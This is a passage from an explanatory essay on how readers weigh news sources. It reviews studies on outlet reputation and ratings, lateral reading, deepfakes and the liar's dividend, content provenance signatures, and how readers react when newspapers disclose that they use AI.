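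How well the result applies outside the laboratory depends on which headlines researchers choose. If their false stories are sillier than the ones people usually meet, the publisher's name will look less useful than it is. *The news we use*, a review of 881 studies of fake news, found that 70 per cent did not mention testing their items beforehand, and that only 27 had rated them for plausibility. Dias and colleagues did better than most. They also took 600 headlines, the ten most successful from each of the 60 sites in the earlier surveys, and compared their plausibility with trust in the site. The correlation fell to 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another, so the publisher's name may matter more for these headlines than for the original 24.

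All these headlines date from 2018 or earlier. If generative AI makes it easy to write false stories that look as ordinary as true ones, readers will be less able to judge a story by its plausibility and will have to rely more on its source. The solvent leak story is already hard to judge by plausibility. Chemical plants sometimes leak, and newspapers sometimes get such stories wrong, so the woman in Ohio cannot learn much from the headline and has good reason to look at who published it.

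Dias and colleagues also argue that emphasising publishers could do harm. They checked the 120 headlines from hyperpartisan and false sites that people had found plausible. Of these, 65 were entirely true, 34 contained some falsehood, and 21 could be neither confirmed nor refuted. A site's bad reputation would therefore have made readers doubt more true headlines than false ones.

The count is right, but a reader's discernment wouldn't necessarily suffer. Suppose she sees the 65 true and 34 false headlines along with 300 true ones from mainstream outlets, and the bad names lower her belief in each of the 99 by ten percentage points. Her average belief in false headlines falls by ten points, but her average belief in true headlines falls by less than two, because most of them come from mainstream outlets. Her discernment therefore improves by about eight points. The harm Dias and colleagues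 describe is real for somebody who reads little except these sites. For most people, the emphasis would probably help slightly, if it had any effect.

### Expert ratings of outlets

An outlet's name doesn't help readers who have never heard of it, so several organisations publish ratings of news sources. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings, including those by NewsGuard, the websites Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media, the professional fact-checkers from Pennycook and Rand's work, and an academic group that included Lasser. The correlations between sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. After the researchers estimated the many missing ratings, a single underlying score could account for 68 per cent of the variation.

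The raters agree much more on how the outlets rank than on which are good enough. In the table, 1 is the highest rating and 0 the lowest.

| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Lasser's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
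| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

NewsGuard treats a site as generally unreliable if it scores below 0.60. Under that rule, two of these raters would pass Common Dreams, a left-wing site, while the others would fail it badly, and the fact-checkers would fail the Chicago Tribune. An outlet that scores close to 0.60 can also get a different label without changing much. In a trial in 2020, Fox News carried NewsGuard's mark for reliable sources, but by September 2022 its score was 0.57.

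Agreement between raters is reassuring only if they formed their opinions independently. Goldman's warning about judges who follow one another applies here, and Lin and colleagues accept that a bias shared by all six sets of ratings would remain in the combined score. They also note that a single rating covers everything an outlet publishes, although low-quality sites often reprint accurate news agency reports. This helps explain why so many plausible headlines from distrusted sites were true.

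*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2020 trial of whether ratings change what people read. The researchers paid a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which put a green shield beside reliable sources and a red one beside unreliable ones in search results and social media feeds. In total, 3,337 people completed both surveys, and the researchers recorded browsing by 968 of them. About 80 per cent of the treatment group still had the extension running in the final week.

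After three to four weeks, the researchers detected no change in how much unreliable news people read, in their beliefs about popular false stories on Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, or in their trust in the media. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects, below a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much results vary within a group).

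One reason is that most people had little room to improve. More than 65 per cent of participants had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial, and the average score of the news they read was 88 out of 100. Among the tenth of participants who read the least reliable news, the average score rose by 5 per cent while the extension was working and by 9 per cent in the two weeks after it stopped. If these readers had learned which sites to avoid, we would expect the effect to last. But the group had fewer than 100 people, and the researchers chose to examine it only after the main result had disappointed them. With ten groups to examine, one could easily improve by chance.

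Ratings may work better when they describe someone the reader knows nothing about. In *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, information about a source's credibility helped people on a realistic simulated social network tell true posts from false ones. The sources seem to have been users of the network, not news outlets, so participants had no reputation to judge them by without the ratings. Participants may also have been more careful about what they shared because their own credibility was at stake, unlike in the headline experiments.

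Organisations that rate news sites have difficulty keeping up with new ones. NewsGuard says on its *News Reliability Ratings* page that it covers more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95 per cent of online engagement with news. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combine existing ratings of 24,000 web domains in more than 100 countries. These lists cover the outlets that people read most, but they are much less likely to cover a site set up three weeks before an election. Readers can't tell from a missing rating whether a new site is honest.

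### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar website by checking what other sources say about it, a method Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew call lateral reading. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), they compared how ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students evaluated websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and study it, and its official-looking logo or web address often misled them. The fact-checkers left almost at once and opened new tabs to search for information about the organisation behind the page. They reached better conclusions in less time.

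Checking what others say about a site works because its owner controls everything on the page but has much less control over what others write about it. Someone who invents an outlet can write a history, a staff list and an ethics policy for it in an afternoon, but will struggle to point to a court record, a rival's report or a library catalogue entry that mentions it.

Schools can teach the habit, at least in the short run. For *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and other colleagues trained teachers in an American city to give six 50-minute lessons in a compulsory government course. Among the 499 students studied, those who had the lessons improved more at judging online material than those in similar classes who did not. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so some of the difference may come from the classes themselves. The students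 also knew they were taking a test, a strong reminder to check sources that they would not have when scrolling at home.

Checking can also backfire. In five experiments published in Nature in 2024, Aslett and colleagues asked people to search online for information about false news articles. Searching made them more likely to believe the articles, especially when it returned poor results. A search for the exact wording of a false story tends to find other pages that repeat it, and the reader may mistake these copies for confirmation. Lateral reading gives some protection because it begins with the source, whereas these participants looked up the story. The woman in Ohio would learn more by searching for the newspaper's name and its past investigations than for its headline about the solvent. But if the newspaper is small, she may find almost nothing about it.

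The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* asked about 97,000 people in 48 markets where they would go to check something important online that they suspected was false. They could choose more than one answer.

| Where people would check | All | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news source they trust | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| An official source, such as a government website | 35% | 37% | 34% |
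| A search engine | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A fact-checking website | 25% | 24% | 25% |
| Comments from other users | 18% | 22% | 17% |
| Social media or a video network | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| An AI chatbot | 9% | 13% | 7% |

When people doubt a piece of information, they are therefore most likely to rely on a source's reputation, though only by a narrow margin. The share who would rely on publishers rises to 43 per cent when it includes people who would use a search engine or social media to find an established news outlet. Younger people are about as likely as older people to name news outlets, but they also name other users and chatbots.

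Education makes a larger difference than age. Among people with little formal education, 29 per cent would turn to a news source they trust, compared with 46 per cent of those with a lot. The share is also lower among people who do not trust most news (34 per cent) than among those who do (46 per cent), so distrustful readers may have fewer ways to find out that a report is true.

Between 41 and 44 per cent of people on the left, in the centre and on the right say they would check a story with a news source they trust, but they may not mean the same source. When the institute asked these people which sources they meant, 39 per cent of those in Britain named the BBC. In the United States the top answers were CNN and Fox News, at 11 per cent each. Two Americans who disagree about a story may therefore each check it with a channel the other distrusts and become more certain, whereas two British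 readers will often check it in the same place.

These answers describe what people say they would do. *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* warns that many people probably overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check. The question also covers only information people already suspect is false, so it leaves out false stories that raise no suspicion.

### How closely trust follows trustworthiness

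The closest thing to a direct measurement is the correlation of 0.90 between the public's average ratings and those of the fact-checkers. This high figure depends heavily on which sites Pennycook and Rand chose. Two-thirds of the 60 sites were hyperpartisan or false, and Nieman Lab reports that the agreement came largely from the very low ratings that both groups gave them. The two groups disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. Someone who gave every mainstream outlet the same high score and every other site the same low score could match the fact-checkers quite well without knowing which newspapers are more trustworthy than others.

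The fact-checkers are also an imperfect standard, since there were only eight of them and they rated the Chicago Tribune far lower than other experts did. None of these studies measured trustworthiness itself, which would mean checking a large random sample of each outlet's reports against the facts. The checks on 120 headlines came closest, but they covered only plausible headlines from bad sites.

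The public's ratings seem hard to manipulate, at least in a survey. Rand and two co-authors (2020) asked 984 Americans to rate news sites and told half of them that their answers would help decide what social media showed. That gave partisans a reason to exaggerate, and the ratings became more divided by party, but mainstream outlets still scored much higher than other sites. An organised campaign with thousands of false accounts would be a much harder test.

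An average also hides the people whose ratings are furthest from it. Republicans distinguished less than Democrats between mainstream outlets and the rest, mostly because they trusted mainstream outlets less. Individual readers make larger errors than the crowd because opposing errors cancel out in an average, but each reader acts on her own opinion. If the woman in Ohio could see the public's average ratings, they would probably help her avoid a site that invents stories, but they would give her little help in choosing between a regional newspaper that reports a leak and a business site that denies it.

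## What a photograph or video proves once it can be generated

If the former employee in Ohio had filmed his supervisor opening the drain valve, the woman would have needed to rely less on his memory, the reporter's questions or the editor's judgement. A good recording could persuade people who knew nothing about who made it. Now that almost anyone can generate a convincing recording, philosophers disagree about how much of this power remains and whether recordings ever had it.

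### How fakes weaken genuine recordings

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the argument with Fallis's example of venomous coral snakes and the harmless king snakes that share their colouring. The more of these king snakes there are, the less a predator learns from the colouring, even though the coral snakes have not changed. In the same way, viewers learn less from a genuine video if convincing fakes of the same kind are common. People used to trust video partly because faking it took a lot of time and money, according to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019).

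We can calculate the effect with likelihood ratios. The reader who thought her mayor had a 0.1 probability of resigning raised it to 0.25 when an anonymous account said he would. Suppose the account now posts a video of him telling his staff that he is leaving. Before generative AI, the probability of such a video appearing might have been 0.2 if he was leaving and 0.01 if he was not, since someone could have faked it with a lookalike or a misleading edit. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the video raises her probability from 0.25 to 0.87.

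Now suppose there is a probability *f* that somebody generates a convincing video like this, whatever the mayor's plans are. The likelihood ratio becomes:

(0.2 + 0.8f) ÷ (0.01 + 0.99f)

| Probability that somebody fakes the video (f) | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the mayor will resign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 10.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.57 |
| 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.33 |

A one per cent chance of a fake almost halves the ratio, because false videos of this kind were so rare before. The true ratio may be lower still, because somebody who invented the resignation has more reason to fake a video of it than somebody who knows it is true.

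Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, replies to Fallis that deepfakes may produce more false positives and still pose a negligible threat. That is probably right about a video of the mayor opening a library, which nobody has much reason to fake. Harris draws a similar contrast between videos of a politician using a slur and uttering a platitude. He also argues that fakes can threaten knowledge before anyone makes them. In his example, a politician's opponents are about to fake a video of a slur when a genuine one surfaces, so they drop the plan. Viewers of the genuine video believe something true, but a fake could very easily have led them to the same belief. The recordings that lose the most value as evidence are therefore the ones that would change people's minds about something important.

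### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, worries more that people will stop believing genuine recordings than that they will believe fakes. She argues that recordings have served as a "backstop" that keeps testimony honest, sometimes by correcting it directly. In 1974, for example, President Nixon denied knowing about the cover-up of the Watergate burglary, and his aides vouched for him in public. A tape from his office then showed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere with the investigation, and he resigned within weeks.

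Rini thinks recordings matter even more as a deterrent. People who know somebody may have filmed an event have a reason to describe it accurately. After Donald Trump fired FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he had tapes of their conversations, but he never produced any. Many observers took this as support for Comey, who knew about Nixon's tapes and so had good reason to speak carefully.

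If recordings lost some of their power to expose fabrications, this would affect even reports that include no video. In the model of an outlet's incentives, if the established newspaper's risk of exposure fell from 0.3 to 0.2, its threshold would drop from 2.7 years' income to 1.8.

Rini expects the damage to come through a series of "backstop crises". In such a crisis, a recording embarrasses a politician, who says it is fake. Experts argue for days about a blink or a lip movement, and the public divides by party. Whichever side is right, everyone learns that people can plausibly dispute a recording. Something like this had already happened in Gabon, where opponents of President Ali Bongo claimed that a video of him, released after he had a stroke, was a deepfake. It was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

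People have known for decades that photographs are easy to alter, and ordinary trust has survived. Rini has several answers to this objection, and the best is that people have been able to check doubtful photographs against video. In 2019, when a strange picture appeared to show Joe Biden with his wife's finger in his mouth, a journalist looked for a video of the event to find out whether it was real. People who doubt a video have no comparable kind of recording to consult.

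She also points out that much of video's force as evidence came from how hard it was to fake quickly. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that none of the many cameras present had captured it, but journalists then found two videos that showed it from different angles. Nobody could plausibly have claimed then that both had been faked overnight.

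### Whether recordings ever spoke for themselves

Rini treats recordings as closer to seeing an event than to hearing testimony about it, because a camera captures things the photographer never noticed, whereas a painting is only as accurate as the painter makes it. She once saw a nineteenth-century painting of a Greek temple in Sicily that did not match her memory of the place, and a photograph convinced her that the painter had changed the view. If people come to treat a video as one more piece of testimony, she argues, it can no longer settle disputes between witnesses.

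Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, compares a camera to an instrument such as a thermometer, which is reliable only if people design, use and maintain it properly. Readers who believe a news photograph rely on a profession that punishes faking, even if they know nothing about the photographer. On this view, deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat less reliable but do not change what kind of evidence a photograph is.

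People were faking photographs and film, and worrying about whether to trust them, long before generative AI. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert sold pictures of the rebels' atrocities that he had assembled from photographs of posed actors, street scenes and the heads of real people. Footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898 included toy boats. In 1884 Stephen Horgan wrote in *Photographic News* that newspapers altered every photograph to some degree before printing it. In 1869, after a photographer had gone on trial over his pictures of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could ever trust a photograph again.

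Although cameras became no harder to abuse, American newspapers later became more trustworthy because photographers began to present themselves as professionals committed to the facts and to use "faker" as an insult. Even so, one tabloid was still printing composite pictures of current scandals in the 1920s.

This is good evidence that faking is old and that people can bring it under control, but readers saw decades of doctored pictures before that happened. The professional rules also worked on people who could lose their jobs, whereas no editor can fire the person behind an anonymous account. Habgood-Coote's other reason for calm, that a convincing deepfake still required skill, many images of the target and a lot of computing power, is out of date. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes photorealistic images and videos as inexpensive to produce at scale.

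Harris argues in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict* that a video's strength as evidence has always depended on its source and context. A video from a reputable broadcaster is strong evidence, while even a very realistic one from an anonymous account is weak. Much of the world knew about the 1969 Moon landing almost as it happened because broadcasters it trusted showed it. People who distrusted those broadcasters came to believe the footage was staged.

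Trust in a source can also make a poor fake convincing. In *Video on demand* (2021), Harris notes that an audience may find even weak video evidence compelling if it comes from a source they trust. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, similarly argues that believability does not depend mainly on technical quality. Harris accepts that people sometimes trust the wrong sources, so his solution works only for viewers who trust the right ones.

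These positions conflict less than they seem to. Fallis claims that fakes make video weaker evidence, and Habgood-Coote agrees but thinks the change is one of degree. Harris's point is consistent with the same calculation, because *f* is much lower for a careful broadcaster's video than for a stranger's. The main disagreement is with Rini's premise that recordings had authority regardless of who supplied them.

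Rini seems to be right that recordings could persuade people who didn't know whether the source was trustworthy, although her comparison with seeing may not be the best explanation. In 2018 a senior Japanese finance official, Junichi Fukuda, denied sexually harassing a reporter. When she then released an audio recording, he said he could not tell whether the voice was his, but the public did not believe him and he soon resigned. People could accept the recording without knowing whether the reporter had a record of telling the truth, as long as they thought she was unlikely to have been able to fake his voice.

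That is enough to support Rini's practical conclusion, even if recordings were never a form of perception. Habgood-Coote suggests that people could manage without recordings as a backstop by checking different sources of testimony against one another. This is possible, but it takes more work, and some people have few others to vouch for them. Rini gives the example of Black Americans, who have used phone videos to prove police brutality to a disbelieving public. The former employee in Ohio would be in a similar position. If he posted his video of the valve himself, a stranger would now have much less reason to believe it, and he would need a newspaper to vouch for him.

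### How much weight moves to the source

Before generative AI, the anonymous account's video of the mayor was almost as convincing as the trusted outlet's report, which had a likelihood ratio of 90. Once fakes are common enough to lower the video's ratio to 1.5, the video adds little support to the account's claim.

But the outlet's reporters also use recordings as evidence. If fakes deceive them more often, the outlet might publish 3 per cent of false stories of this kind instead of 1 per cent. If it still publishes 90 per cent of the true ones, the ratio of its publication rate for true stories to its rate for false ones falls from 90 to 30, and its report raises her belief only to 0.77.

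| Belief that the mayor will resign, after | Fakes rare | Fakes cheap |
|---|---|---|
| The anonymous account's claim | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The account's claim and its video | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| The trusted outlet's report alone | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The outlet's advantage over the account with a video grows from 4 percentage points to 44, even though the outlet has become less reliable. A reader who wants to know about the mayor therefore has more reason than before to look for a source she trusts and to check that it still deserves her trust.

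An outlet can limit its own losses by making checks that a reader cannot. Its reporters can ask for the original file, compare the room in the video with the mayor's office, call the people who appear in it and look for other footage of the meeting. These checks take time, so a poor outlet will find it harder than a rich one to keep its ratio at 90.

### What experiments show about belief and doubt

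In an experiment published in 2020, 2,005 British adults watched a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump a rude name. Two groups saw clips, lasting 4 or 26 seconds, that did not reveal the deception. A third saw the whole video, in which the actor Jordan Peele appears beside the false Obama and warns viewers about deepfakes. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump the name.

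| Answer | 4-second clip | 26-second clip | Full video with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14.9% | 16.4% | 16.9% |
| Don't know | 35.1% | 36.9% | 27.5% |

The clips deceived no more people than the full video, but they left more people unsure. People who were unsure also reported slightly lower trust in news on social media. The researchers concluded that deepfakes reduce this trust by causing uncertainty, and estimated a tiny indirect effect of 0.015 points on their trust scale. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for the uncertainty, because people were randomly assigned a video but not whether they felt unsure, and overall trust hardly differed between the groups. The experiment also had no group that watched an unrelated video, so some of the difference in uncertainty may be due to Peele's explanation.

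Video was also no more deceptive than other formats in two experiments with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. In the first, participants scrolled through a feed of real news about Democratic presidential candidates. Some feeds also included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, audio, text or a comic sketch. The video deceived 42 per cent of those who saw it, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, an announcement from Washington University in St. Louis. People were more likely to doubt a scandal that reflected badly on their own party, whatever the evidence.

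Both sets of results suggest that an early deepfake was little more persuasive than the same false story in text. They don't show how persuasive current fakes are. The Obama video dates from 2018, and many viewers may have rejected it because the words were so unlike him.

Looking closely is not a reliable way to recognise a fake. LeeYouk cites a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, which found that people's ability to detect deepfakes was not significantly better than chance, though some kinds of training and assistance helped. *Can deepfakes manipulate us*, a 2025 review, cites research in which people did no better than chance with videos and overestimated their own ability. If someone judges at chance, a video's looking real to her has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it gives her no evidence that the video is real. She might learn more by asking whether the mayor in a video was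 in town that day than by studying his lips.

### Politicians who call real evidence fake

When the public knows that convincing fakes exist, dishonest people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend." In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether the tactic works, using five online experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022.

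Participants saw a real story about an embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. In two of the experiments, some read a transcript and others watched the video. The politician then either said nothing or called the story false and misleading, in a false denial written by the researchers. One version of the denial stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other rallied supporters against the politician's opponents.

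| Change in support for the politician, compared with silence (s.d.) | Transcript, 2021 | Transcript, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial that stressed uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Denial that rallied supporters | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

In 2021, 44 per cent of people who read the transcript said they would not support a politician who stayed silent. The share fell to between 32 and 34 per cent when the politician called the story false. Williamson notes in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that this denial also worked better than apologising, and worked on voters from different parties. A fact-check could remove the gain in support.

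In the philosophers' dispute, the video results support Rini's view that a recording can have force without a known source behind it. Schiff and colleagues cropped the news banners out of the clips, so participants saw no outlet's name, yet most of the denials failed. The support is limited because participants may have assumed that researchers would show them genuine clips.

The same results give a reason to expect this protection to weaken. The researchers predicted that denials would work less well against video because people think video is harder to fake than text. If that was the reason, video's advantage should shrink as people learn how easy faking it has become. The last of these experiments took place the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, well before cheap, convincing generated video was widely available. Repeating the experiment with today's viewers would be one of the most useful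 tests of Rini's prediction.

### What a signed file can and cannot prove

Camera makers, software companies and some publishers hope to restore some of recordings' value as evidence by attaching provenance data, which is signed information about a file's origin and edits. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA.

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of the open valve with a camera that supports the standard. The camera calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the image. It combines the hash with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the result with a secret digital key. When an editor crops the picture, her software records the change, calculates a new hash and adds another signature that refers back to the first. The newspaper can then sign the version it publishes.

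Software on the reader's computer then recalculates the hash and checks the signature against a certificate that identifies the signer. If everything matches, the reader knows that nobody has altered the file since the last signature and that whoever signed it had the newspaper's key.

The reader does not know whether the picture shows what the caption says. The valve could belong to a different plant, or the liquid could be water. Somebody could also generate an image, display it on a good screen and photograph the screen with a camera that signs its pictures. LeeYouk notes that these credentials can verify where content came from without establishing that it is accurate. The reader still has to decide whether to believe the signer.

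The data is also easy to lose. A screenshot copies the image but not the data attached to it, and social media platforms often remove that data when people upload files. Some companies therefore also hide a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, in the image itself, though someone determined enough can damage the watermark by editing the image.

LeeYouk describes an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files that carried standard signals of AI origin. The platforms labelled only 61 per cent of these files, and only 33 per cent of the deepfakes that experts had identified in high-risk areas.

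The absence of a deepfake label is weak evidence that a video is genuine. Suppose a platform labels a third of deepfakes and never labels a genuine video by mistake. A genuine video is then about 1.5 times (1 ÷ 0.67) as likely as a fake to be unlabelled. Seeing no label would raise a viewer's belief that the video is genuine only from 0.5 to 0.6. Missing provenance data is also weak evidence of fakery, because most genuine photographs were taken on old cameras that don't record it or shared on platforms that remove it.

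Most of the trials that LeeYouk reviews tested simple labels for AI-generated content, with mixed results. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels reduced belief in misleading posts, whether they described how the content was made or warned that it might mislead. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels also reduced belief in false claims with generated pictures. But their participants became more willing to believe false claims with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled generated ones. They seem to have treated the label as a judgement of the claim, although it described only the picture.

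More detailed information may prevent some of this confusion, but the evidence is thin. LeeYouk built a feed in which creators could disclose which parts of an image they had generated and why, and asked 15 people to each assess nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The viewers used the disclosures to judge the creators, but even when they thought well of a disclosure, they did not always trust what the picture showed. That response is sensible, though 15 people are too few to show how the public would behave.

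Some writers doubt that better technology can solve the problem. *Pyrite or Panic* (Wilde, 2025) argues for institutional backstops over digital ones. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues that a certificate of authenticity is useless to people who distrust whoever issued it. A Republican who distrusts CNN will not believe its footage just because CNN has signed it. Provenance data has a more modest use. It can stop a forger from passing off a fake as CNN's, which helps people who already have good reason to trust a publisher find what it really produced.

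Confirming who published a picture doesn't show that it is genuine, because the publisher may have altered it. In January 2026 the White House posted on X an altered photograph of a civil rights lawyer whom federal agents had arrested after a protest at a church in Minnesota. She appeared to be sobbing, but in the version the homeland security secretary had already posted, her face was calm. The White House account was real and had not been hacked, and when people objected, an official replied that the memes would continue.

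A valid signature would have shown viewers only that the picture came from the White House, which they already knew. A full editing history might have revealed the change, but only if the editing software had recorded it and X had kept and displayed the record. Viewers could tell that the photograph had been altered because they could compare it with a second version. If the White House had been the only source, they would have had to judge the picture by what its publisher stood to lose. A newspaper that altered a news photograph like this would risk losing subscribers and would probably dismiss the person responsible. The White House has no subscribers, and its official had treated the alteration as a joke, so knowing the source gave viewers little reason to believe the picture.

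## How readers respond when a news outlet uses AI

Readers who can no longer tell whether a photograph is real by looking at it have to rely more on the newspaper that prints it. But newspapers use generative AI too, usually without saying so, and many readers trust an outlet less when they learn that it uses AI.

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The articles came from 1,528 American newspapers, which published them online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram classed 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and another 3.9 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1 per cent.

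This count depends heavily on how often the detector, Pangram, flags human-written articles by mistake. If it did so 5 per cent of the time, about half of the flagged articles would be false alarms. To measure this, the researchers ran it on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT to write one. It flagged five, or 0.1 per cent. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be false alarms.

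The check is reassuring but imperfect. It used opinion articles from three national newspapers, whereas many of the flagged articles are local weather reports, which are formulaic even when people write them. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, which benefits if its product looks accurate. A rival detector, GPTZero, gave the same result as Pangram for 98 per cent of a sample that Pangram had classed as human-written, but for only 78 per cent of a sample classed as AI-generated. The true share could therefore be a couple of points lower than the reported share, though errors are unlikely to account for most of it. Pangram also cannot show whether a "mixed" article is a reporter's draft that AI polished or an AI draft that a reporter rewrote.

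Small papers used AI much more than large ones. Pangram flagged 9.3 per cent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 per cent at larger ones. The rate was high for stories about weather and technology and low for those about crime and war. It also varied by owner, from under 1 per cent at Hearst's papers to over 15 per cent at Boone Newsmedia's local papers.

AI text at the best-known newspapers appears mostly in the opinion pages. Pangram flagged 4.6 per cent of opinion articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal that summer, but only 0.7 per cent of other articles. Guest contributors, such as politicians and executives, wrote most of the flagged opinion articles, while regular columnists hardly used AI. The flagged share of these papers' opinion articles rose from 0.1 per cent in 2022 to 3.4 per cent in 2025, so the figures for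 late 2026 are probably higher.

Russell and colleagues read 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it. A reader therefore learns almost nothing from the absence of a label. If the same disclosure rate held for all the flagged articles, seeing no label would lower the probability that AI had helped to write an article only from 9.1 to about 8.9 per cent. The researchers found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers, while 12 allowed AI use and two banned it.

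The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human-written. They found at least one made-up or wrong claim, such as an invented quotation or an incorrect date, in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones. AI may not account for the whole difference, because small papers with few editors publish more AI text and might make more mistakes anyway. Still, a reader who learns that AI wrote an entire article has good reason to trust it less, unless she also learns that somebody checked it.

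### What disclosure costs an outlet

Experiments can separate readers' reaction to an AI label from their reaction to the writing by showing the same text with and without the label. For *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon (2023) asked 1,483 Americans to read one of three AI-generated articles, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. All three carried the name of an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press". Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a label saying the outlet had used AI to generate the article.

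Participants who saw the label rated the outlet's trustworthiness 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.9 among those who saw no label. The difference is small, about 0.17 standard deviations, but unlikely to be due to chance. The label made no clear difference to how accurate or fair people thought the article was.

A reader can trust an outlet less while thinking its article just as accurate, because trust in an outlet is partly a prediction about its next report. The reader might find nothing wrong with an article about *Barbie* and still worry about what the same methods would produce on a harder subject.

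The experiment may understate the effect, because a name like "Intelligent Press" could itself make people think of AI. Among people who saw no label and left a comment, 19 per cent mentioned AI. The outlet also had no reputation that could have softened or worsened the reaction. The loss of trust came mostly from people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work. The use of AI did not make people who distrusted the news trust the outlet more, although some publishers had hoped it would.

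Some participants also saw a list of the news reports the AI had based the article on. The label lowered trust mainly when this list was missing. A list of sources gives readers something to check and lets them rely on the reputations of other outlets, which matters most when they know nothing about the outlet they are reading.

Labels can also change what people think of a news item. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi on headlines labelled "AI-generated". The label made people think a headline was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. Since this happened with human-written headlines too, people were reacting to the label rather than the quality of the writing. A label that lowers belief in true and false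 headlines equally doesn't help readers tell them apart.

These headline results differ from Toff and Simon's finding that accuracy ratings hardly changed. This may be because a headline gives readers little to judge, so they rely more on the label than they would with a full article, where they can form their own opinion.

Disclosing the use of AI also reduces trust outside news. In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments on AI disclosure, with more than 3,000 participants in total. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026), disclosure reduced trust whether or not people already suspected that AI was involved. Schilke and Reimann argue that this happens because people see using AI as a less legitimate, or less proper, way to do the work.

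Prajod and colleagues tested whether a fuller explanation would help. Forty people recruited around a research institute each read 12 short articles over three sessions. The first session included no disclosures. In the other two, one group saw a single line about the use of AI, while the other saw a paragraph with a description of what the AI had done, a statement that a human editor had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors. Participants rated each article and its invented outlet, could spend a token to see the article's original source, and said whether they would subscribe.

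| Average result | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in the outlet (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The analysis covered only 34 people, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest results were that detailed disclosures lowered trust in lifestyle articles, from 9.9 to 9.2, and that only 22 per cent of people would subscribe when a detailed disclosure said AI had written most of the text. Everyone had read the articles without disclosures first, so some of the decline may reflect tiredness or growing suspicion. Neither would easily explain why the group shown one-line disclosures was more willing to subscribe than the group shown detailed ones.

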